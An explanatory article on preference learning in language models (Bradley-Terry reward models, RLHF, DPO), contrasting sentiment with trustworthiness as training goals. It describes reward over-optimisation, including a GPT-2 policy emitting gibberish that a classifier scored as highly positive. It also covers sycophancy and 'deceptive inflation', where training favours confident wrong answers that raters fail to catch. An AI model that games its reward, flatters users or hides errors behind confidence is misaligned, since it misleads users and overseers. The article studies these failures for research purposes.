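# Trustworthiness and sentiment as learned objectives in preference-trained language models

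## What it means to train a model for tone or trustworthiness

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. A chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to answer people rather than just continue their text. Much of this further training is preference learning, in which people pick the best of several outputs for the same prompt and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people pick. People can judge outputs by almost any criterion, including how positive the text sounds or how much the answer deserves to be believed. The procedure is the same for both of these goals, but one may be harder to reach than the other.

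### Preference learning, step by step

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers take a model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good examples of the task to get the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They give it a prompt $x$, sample two answers, and ask a person which is better. The chosen answer is written $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$.

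Why comparisons, and not marks out of ten? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of this pipeline to language models at OpenAI, report that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful. (Their raters chose among four options at a time, to spread the cost of reading the prompt. Two options make the mathematics easier to follow.)

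The next step turns the choices into a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that every answer has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two qualities:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to the better answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Developers then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs a single number, by minimising

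$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, that pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the pair adds about 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so adding an amount that depends on the prompt alone to both scores doesn't change it. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show which answer was better. The size of the gap reflects the share of raters who prefer an answer, so an answer that nearly everyone prefers gets a large gap even if it is only slightly better.

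In the last step the developers tune the language model itself, now called the policy, to score well without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy favours outputs that were improbable under the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because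 the raters judged only style. Developers usually maximise the objective by reinforcement learning (sampling outputs, scoring them and shifting probability towards the high scorers), hence the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential deserves some attention. Suppose raters favour one answer over another by 55 to 45, a barely visible lean, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^2$, or about seven. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum, but a faint and consistent taste among raters can still turn into a strong habit in the model.

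Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same place without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one takes the gap between two answers. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which tuning has changed an answer's probability. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss then leaves a loss on the policy alone:

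$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. This method is simpler to run, but it uses the same human choices, so any flaws in them carry over to the trained model.

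Neither version contains a term for cheerfulness or truth. Developers describe the property they want in their instructions to raters, and training then depends on the raters' judgments, which may not follow those instructions. The reward is a single number that depends only on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$.

### Three meanings of sentiment

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she mailed her visa application two days after the deadline, and asks whether she should book her flights now. The chatbot replies, calmly and kindly, that the office will almost certainly refuse a late application, and that she would do better to keep her money and apply in the next round. She thanks it sincerely, because she was about to pay for the tickets.

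That reply is calm and kind in tone, its content is bad news, and the user is grateful for it, whatever she feels about the visa. People use "sentiment" to mean the tone, the content or the user's reaction, and a system can make any one of these more positive without changing the others. A breezy "Go ahead, you'll be fine!" would do well on all three for about a month, until the user found out it was wrong.

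*Text sentiment* here means how positive or negative a text is, as judged by readers or by a classifier (a program trained to sort text into positive and negative). A single sentiment score mixes voice with content. The visa reply might well score as negative because it talks about refusal and lateness, however gently. Researchers who build these classifiers have long known about this problem. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) points out that most work tries to detect the speaker's sentiment from the utterance alone, and gives the example of a speaker who mentions that millions of people have lost their homes. The event is terrible, but the sentence doesn't show whether she is sad about it, so whoever builds the classifier has to decide beforehand how to score her statement.

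*User sentiment* is how the user feels, as inferred from replies, reactions or ratings. The closest concept in the older literature is the reader's emotion, which *EmoBank* (2022), a large collection of emotion-labeled sentences, records separately from the writer's. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) cites a study of blogs in which positive feelings in readers tended to go with positive feelings in writers, which is presumably why people so readily use one as a stand-in for the other. An annotator who guesses how a reader would feel is still working from the text, whereas a thumbs-up also reflects the actual user's hopes and mood. Users also usually click before they have found out whether the answer was any good.

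### Trust, and being worthy of it

The same kind of confusion affects trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* starts by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the trusted party. It also distinguishes justified trust, which the evidence supports, from well-grounded trust, where the other party really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, as when someone weighs the evidence sensibly but still relies on a crook.

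In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that attitudes of trust are easy to study but give no useful evidence about whether the people being trusted deserve it. She mentions a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These figures describe only the respondents, because people can hold an attitude without any regard to the evidence. For example, professionals gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. O'Neill also rejects the marketing claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

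She also says that trustworthiness is hard to study directly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. A fraud that anyone can detect fails at once. A similar filter can operate when a model is trained, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Raters mark down only the errors they notice, so if a confident manner makes errors harder to notice, training will favour the confident manner.

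Even a large number of ratings may not make up for this. O'Neill's later *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019) accepts that consumer rankings can help people place trust, but only when a representative sample of respondents has judged a standardised product. Preference data for chatbots seems unlikely to meet either condition, because the raters are whoever the contractor hired or whoever chose to click, and the product is a different answer for every prompt.

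Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in a language model. On an influential view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Annette Baier, trust is more than reliance because it can be betrayed. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray him, so he relied on it without trusting it. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can trust objects, as a climber trusts her rope when she stops wondering whether it will hold. The work on language models mostly needs only a minimal notion that both sides could accept. *Trustworthiness* is whether a model's outputs deserve reliance, and *perceived trust* is how far people rely on them or say they would. But if trusting means no longer questioning, as Nguyen argues, a user who trusts a model's answers has also stopped checking them, so her approval carries less and less information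 about whether they are right.

Warmth is partly a matter of tone and partly a matter of seeming trustworthy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as how strongly it gives users the impression that it means well, an impression "signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability". The definition comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that says people judge others partly by whether they seem to intend help or harm. Under this definition, seeming trustworthy is part of being warm, so a rater who is asked which of two answers seems more trustworthy will partly be reporting warmth, even if she is conscientious.

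Good intent matters to trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both willingness and competence as conditions for it. But a warm manner is at most evidence of willingness, not of competence, such as knowing the visa rules.

### One word, several bundles

Another complication is that technical papers use "trustworthiness" for different sets of qualities. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) takes it to mean the extent to which outputs are "reliable, safe, and ethically aligned". Its survey of earlier work lists six components: truthfulness, toxicity, fairness, robustness (performance under varied conditions, including deliberate attacks), privacy and machine ethics (recognising and respecting moral principles). Its own tests cover five aspects, with stereotypical bias standing in for fairness and no test of robustness. Li and colleagues chose these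 five partly because the problems are easy to elicit and have established benchmarks. That is a sensible way to design a study, but the resulting list should not be read as a definition of trustworthiness.

O'Neill looks for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. Her list and the benchmarks overlap on truthfulness and little else. A model could keep every secret, never use a slur, recognise every wrong act in an ethics test, and still give the wrong dose of a medicine. The same training can also improve one component and worsen another, as it did with ethics scores and truthfulness in tests by Li and colleagues. So a claim that a method makes models "more trustworthy" can't be assessed without knowing which quality improved and whether the others were measured.

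Two narrower terms are easier to pin down.

- *Calibration* is agreement between expressed confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a model attaches "90% sure" to a hundred answers and about ninety of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration belongs to a track record, so a single answer, right or wrong, cannot show it.
- *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term for outputs that echo a user's beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong, and they caution that research communities define neither sycophancy nor warmth uniformly. Li and colleagues suggest that general-purpose preference data, especially the part that rewards helpfulness, makes models more inclined to agree with what users claim. They offer this as a postulated explanation for one of their results, and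 did not test it separately.

Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on more than its tone. "You're right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong, and a reader can't tell that from the words alone.

### What a rater can see

Raters can choose the happier of two sentences just by reading them, but they often need outside information to choose the more trustworthy of two answers. They may need to check a pharmacology database or a visa office's rules, or know how often the model has been right before.

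In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues taught a model a positive or a descriptive style with about 5,000 human comparisons. For summaries they collected 60,000, and raters then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Because a copied sentence is quick to verify, the researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying and little else. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked thirty from each source, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the original supported. But the raters' preferences were a much less useful guide to whether a summary was good overall.

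Summaries are relatively easy to check for accuracy because the source text is in the prompt. Most questions people ask a chatbot come with no such text, so the rater must already know the answer, look it up, or go by how the reply sounds.

The contrast is not absolute. Raters can look things up, and a reward model starts as a language model, so it brings some knowledge of the world to its scoring. People also don't always agree about tone. On four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the hired raters matched the researchers' picks 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts, so sentiment was, if anything, more disputed. But more readers or clearer instructions can settle a dispute about tone from the same two sentences, while rereading the visa reply will not show whether the office accepts late applications.

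## What theory predicts when a proxy is optimised

The penalised objective has an exact optimum, so we can calculate how a given preference among raters would change a model. At that optimum, tuning has multiplied the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

### A taste for glowing replies

Suppose the starting model answers a certain kind of prompt with a glowing reply 10% of the time and a neutral reply 90% of the time, so the odds of a glowing reply start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that the reward model scores every glowing reply 2 points higher than a neutral one.

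| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Glowing replies after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

With a gap of 2, raters still chose the neutral reply 12% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the model gives a neutral reply only about once in 2,400 prompts.

Much weaker preferences produce the same result when the penalty is smaller. If raters favour glowing replies by only 55 to 45, the share of glowing replies rises from 10% to about 99% at $\beta = 0.03$. Ziegler and colleagues used that coefficient for their Reddit summaries, although they rescaled rewards to a variance of one, so the units are not exactly comparable.

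The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because a change of tone adds little KL divergence. Moving from 10% to 100% glowing replies, with the mix of glowing replies unchanged, adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment model 10 nats. The penalty is high for text that the starting model would hardly ever produce, but the starting model already produces glowing replies fairly often.

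Actual training moves toward the optimum given by the formula but only approximates it. Ziegler and colleagues checked this by using a sentiment classifier as a known reward and estimating the best possible policy from many reweighted samples. After two million training samples, their policies still scored well below the optimum for the same KL, and longer training closed most of the gap.

### A rater who misses errors

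The numbers in this second example are invented. A rater compares a confident wrong answer ("Yes, the visa office accepts late applications") with a hedged honest one ("Probably not, but check with the office"). She spots the error 30% of the time and then always rejects the wrong answer. When she misses it, she picks the confident answer 80% of the time because it sounds better informed.

The wrong answer wins $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of comparisons, even though the rater never prefers an answer she knows to be wrong. This gives a reward gap of $\log(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 11. If the starting model gave the confident wrong answer 10% of the time, the tuned model gives it 55% of the time.

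Write $d$ for the probability that she spots the error and $c$ for how often she picks the confident answer when she doesn't. The wrong answer wins a share $(1-d)c$ of comparisons, so the honest answer comes out ahead only if

$$d > 1 - \frac{1}{2c}$$

The threshold is 37.5% when $c = 0.8$. It falls to about 17% if confidence sways her only 60% of the time, and rises to 44% if it sways her 90% of the time. Near the threshold, small differences between raters have a large effect. With the same $\beta$ and the same starting model, a rater who spots 45% of errors instead of 30% would reduce the probability of the wrong answer from 10% to about 1%.

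Hiring more raters like her doesn't help. More comparisons only estimate the 56% more precisely, and a majority vote makes things worse. Three such raters, judging independently, would choose the wrong answer 59% of the time, and training on their majority votes would multiply the odds of that answer by about 37. The developers might not notice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with each other won't remove it.

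How often a rater catches a false answer also depends on the question. The same rater might catch 90% of wrong sums but only 10% of wrong claims about visa offices. A reward model that can tell these questions apart would then favour honesty when the question is a sum, but confidence when it is about a visa office. Tests on easily checked questions would show the trained model becoming more truthful, but they would not measure its truthfulness on other questions.

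*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a general version of this. If raters see only part of what happened, preference learning favours policies whose results look good to them. A policy that maximises the raters' impression shows at least one of two failures: "deceptive inflation", where the system makes its results look better than they are, and "overjustification", where it gives up real quality to make a good impression. The confident visa answer is an example of inflation. An honest model that buried a two-line answer under a page of references to look careful would be an example of overjustification.

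*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct. Its example is a weather reporter that learns from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody records the sunshine, so the developers can't grade answers about it directly. A system that reports its best guess about the sunshine and one that predicts what the graders would accept would both get full marks on everything the graders can check. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't give the odds of ending up with either system, so an honest one could still be likely.

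### Over-optimisation curves

In both worked examples, the reward model reproduced the raters' preferences exactly. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and make mistakes of their own, and tuning makes the responses they overrate more likely.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces two outputs 49% of the time each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third output 2% of the time, with true acceptability of 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature, which gives the third output the highest reward. The reward would still look sound in a check on typical samples, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. As the penalty shrinks, the model puts more of its probability on the worst output.

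Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language models are optimised against a proxy reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold model, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels, and then optimised against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They optimised with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

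With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

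Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty did less than one might hope. It stopped training earlier on the curve, but at any given KL the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. (The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.)

According to Gao and colleagues, the gold score falls instead of levelling off mainly because some features track quality only within the range of the training data. For example, longer answers might be better among ordinary answers, so the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy ends up writing answers far longer than any the reward model learned from. Cheerfulness could easily behave in the same way. If the proxy were instead true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on noise, but quality would still rise whenever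 the proxy did.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, and correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline in these methods can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

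Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats of KL, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40% if $p$ is close to one. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and noiseless labels, the predicted square-root-of-log curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. They have not yet tested it on human preferences.

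A KL limit is not always a safeguard either. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses "catastrophic Goodhart", a 2024 result about proxies that occasionally give enormous scores. With such a proxy, a policy can reach any average score with almost no increase in KL, by giving a tiny probability to the outputs with the most extreme scores. The paper proposes a different penalty based on Rényi divergence, which limits how much weight those outputs can get.

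Another remedy is to choose better comparisons. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) selects outputs for comparison so that they cover the distributions tuning may reach. A simpler approach is to keep collecting comparisons from the policy as it changes. Ziegler and colleagues found that this made little difference for positive or descriptive style, but it mattered for summarisation, where a model tuned only on early comparisons often wrote inaccurate summaries.

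All of these remedies bring the reward model closer to its labels. In the gold-model experiments, the gap between the two is the only mismatch, because the gold model defines quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. In the visa example, a reward model that matched its labels perfectly would still score the wrong answer 0.24 points higher. Random labelling errors are much less harmful because they cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a rater who falls for confident answers errs in the same direction every time. Aouad and colleagues also trained on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, and found the same trend.

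### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the case where theory has gone furthest in tracing a rater's bias through to the model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $p$ be the starting model's share of replies that endorse the belief, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over endorsing and correcting replies. Optimal tuning then changes the share of endorsing replies by

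$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The formula works for any trait that a reply either has or lacks. For the glowing replies at $\beta = 1$ ($p = 0.1$, $m_1 = e^2$, $m_0 = 1$), it gives a rise of 35 percentage points, from 10% to 45%, as in the table.

Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor $p(1-p)$ that a starting model confident in its knowledge, which therefore nearly always corrects the user, is effectively immune. This seems right only for moderate tuning. If the starting model endorses the false belief in one reply in a thousand, the reward for endorsing it is 2 points higher, and $\beta$ is 0.2, then the tuned model endorses it 96% of the time.

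Whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the sign of $m_1 - m_0$. Under very light tuning, the sign depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. Under heavier tuning, the few highest scores dominate, and the direction can reverse. Suppose that the starting model endorses and corrects equally often, every endorsement scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for an excellent 1% that score 5. At $\beta = 1$, endorsements rise slightly, from 50% to 52%. Under the heavier tuning of $\beta = 0.5$, they fall to 3%. If a few very charming endorsements had the top scores instead, heavier tuning could increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average.

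If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average reward gap between endorsing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that raters choose the endorsing one. This average can favour correction even when raters usually prefer endorsement, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for endorsement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards endorsement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they haven't tested this.

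The researchers tested the link between reward and behaviour. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling with a separate model made the chosen answers more sycophantic as $n$ grew, and on the others it made them less so. The theory therefore predicted the direction of change correctly in both cases, and on most prompts the change was towards correction. However, the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of reply and did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for an encouraging tone.

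Sycophancy may not come only from biased raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model learned sycophantic agreement through DPO on data with no blatant examples of it. In that data, 5.9% of the chosen replies showed any agreement, against 6.4% of the rejected ones, so the model can't simply have learned that agreeing replies are preferred.

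### What a correction has to know

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the tuned policy that keeps sycophancy from increasing. To make this change, developers subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief. When $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, the penalty is $\lambda = \beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, which equals the reward gap when that gap is uniform. The penalty returns sycophancy to its starting level but no lower. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the researchers expect any practical detector to have errors that tuning could exploit. Someone must also know which beliefs are false, which is even harder, and the visa rater didn't know.

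Attempts to edit the bias towards agreement out of reward models have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed the internal direction that separates agreement from disagreement in several reward models and measured how often each one switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one. On multiple-choice arithmetic, the rate fell from 60% to 42% in one model and rose from 76% to 89% in another.

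*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that asking people which answer is better inevitably produces sycophancy, that no amount of preference data can fix this, and that negative constraints would be a sounder basis for training. More data from the same raters would not help, but in the visa example the rater's preference flips once she catches more than 37.5% of errors, even though the question stays the same. A rater enforcing negative constraints also has to notice when an answer breaks them.

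*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers need outside knowledge when feedback is biased in some contexts, because a limited number of comparisons may not reveal which way the true preference goes. The paper proposes a "calibration oracle" that flags the contexts where feedback is unreliable, so that developers can direct their questions accordingly. Building such an oracle requires finding out where raters go wrong.

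Preference data can't supply that information by themselves. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a bias term for each annotator to DPO, which helps when annotators differ from one another. But if they all favour an attribute such as confidence equally, the data look the same whether or not it makes answers better, and the formulas above apply either way. The 30% and the 80% in the visa example are inputs to the theory. To learn their real values, researchers have to use answers whose correctness has been independently established and count how often people prefer the wrong ones, as the studies of human readers do.

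## Experiments that use sentiment as the reward

Sentiment is one of the easiest rewards to compute. A classifier can score millions of texts with very little computation, and anyone can check the results by reading the texts. Some experiments reward the sentiment of the text, and others reward the sentiment of the user.

### A reward learned from product reviews

Ziegler and colleagues started with a reward they could compute exactly. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log odds as the reward:

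$$r_s(x,y) = \log \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid x,y)}{1 - P(\text{positive} \mid x,y)}$$

A text scores 0 if the classifier assigns it a 50% probability of being positive, 2 at 88%, and 8 at 99.97%. These scores are log odds, which have no upper limit, so a text that is already plainly positive can still score higher by being more effusive.

The policy was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million parameters. It received an excerpt from a book and generated the next 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers used a simulated rater instead of a human one, and it always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as using the classifier's scores directly as the reward.

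These runs held the KL divergence near 8 nats. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the policy answered every published prompt with the same string of words, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly" and went on to repeat "easily". A policy trained with a bonus for varied output produced different gibberish. Both policies averaged a score of about 8, which means the classifier rated their output 99.97% positive. The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores for strings like these were meaningless. This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, but it is easy to catch because anyone who read the output would see that training had failed.

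### Happy fiction, judged by people

For the main experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and replaced the simulated rater with people hired through Scale AI. Each rater read a book excerpt and four possible continuations of about a sentence each, then picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers instructed raters to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood implied by events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Because these instructions left a lot of room for interpretation, the researchers added about 50 comparisons they had judged themselves.

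Training on 5,000 choices was enough for the tuned model to beat the starting model 88% of the time on 1,024 new excerpts, with three raters voting on each. (The paper's introduction gives 86%, which is the figure for descriptive style in its results table.) A model trained on 20,000 choices won only 52% of comparisons against the one trained on 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs so little data because pretrained language models already represent sentiment well. Earlier research had found that such models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

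They also compared the human-trained model with one trained on the Amazon classifier. Raters preferred the human-trained model's continuation for 77% of excerpts.

The published samples make the reason fairly clear. Positive Amazon reviews praise a product, whereas happy fiction shows people enjoying themselves or being kind to each other. In a tense scene between two characters, Gunnar and Ailia, the classifier-trained model had someone say "I love this whole room", which sounds like a line from a hotel review. The human-trained model had Gunnar smile at Ailia and wait for her to smile back. Given an excerpt about a story concerning a local politician, the classifier-trained model recommended reading the story again.

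Both kinds of text are positive, and nothing in a review classifier's training would make it score the second kind higher. The KL penalty can't fix this, since "I love this whole room" is an ordinary English sentence that the starting model might well produce. Better optimisation would only have produced more sentences like it. The classifier lacked examples of happy fiction, which the human raters supplied with a few thousand choices.

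The human-trained model, however, tended to add smiles. The paper's appendix prints nine of its continuations for three random excerpts, and seven contain a smile, compared with two of nine from the classifier-trained model and none from the starting model. Nine samples are too few to estimate a rate, but some of the smiles are clearly out of place. In one excerpt, three people have come to a police station about men who terrify the local villagers. In the continuation, the constable waves them in with a smile, and his eyes twinkle as he listens. Raters had to judge only how happy a continuation was, so they had no instruction to penalize smiles that didn't fit the scene.

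The raters who judged the final models came from the same pool whose choices had trained the human-trained model. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". It shows that the model has learned to satisfy these raters, but not that their choices reflect what the researchers wanted. If the raters liked mentions of smiles, the model would learn to write about smiles, and the same raters would then favor its text in the evaluation. The classifier-trained model didn't have this advantage, so the 77% probably overstates how much happier the human-trained model's text was. The researchers published samples so that readers could judge the text.

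### How far the raters agreed

People often disagreed about which of four short continuations was the happiest. Besides the 38% agreement between researchers and hired raters, the paper's main text gives about 60% among the researchers themselves. The appendix, which draws on 100 questions that both groups answered, assigns the figures differently:

| Who agreed | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
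| Random picks | 25% | 25% |
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a hired rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The main text seems to report the figures for two hired raters as agreement between researchers and raters. This affects the comparison between tasks, because in the appendix's figures, researchers and hired raters agreed more often about sentiment than about summaries, although the margins of error (5 points either way) overlap.

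A rough calculation also supports the appendix. Suppose every question has one consensus answer and people who miss it pick at random among the other three. Agreement of 38% between hired raters then implies that each picks the consensus answer 56% of the time, and agreement of 62% between researchers implies 78%. A researcher and a hired rater should then agree on about 47% of questions, which is closer to 44% than to 38%.

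Training worked despite this disagreement, because random mistakes mostly cancel out. Many of the disputed choices were also between continuations that were about equally happy. An earlier version of the experiment had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as raters got used to the changing output, and averaging doesn't correct that kind of error.

### A reversed sign

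During the project, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that raters would score as low as possible. The researchers had instructed raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

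The bug also showed that the opposite of "positive and happy" under this reward was offensive text rather than grief or gloom. The instructions had combined a judgement about mood with a rule about offensive content, and texts that broke the rule got the lowest scores. A single reward number doesn't distinguish between the two. Combining them was harmless in normal training, since a model can easily be cheerful and inoffensive at once.

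### Sentiment as a test of training methods

Rafailov and colleagues used sentiment to compare DPO with other methods. They gave GPT-2-large the openings of IMDb film reviews and trained it to continue them positively. In each training pair, the preferred continuation was the one that a sentiment classifier rated more likely to be positive. They then scored the trained policies with the same classifier.

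This setup lets researchers plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. A more efficient method achieves higher reward at the same KL. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved higher reward at every KL than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. Errors in a learned reward model therefore can't explain PPO's disadvantage. Both methods have the same objective, but PPO came less close to optimising it, much as the policies of Ziegler and colleagues had stopped short of their optimum.

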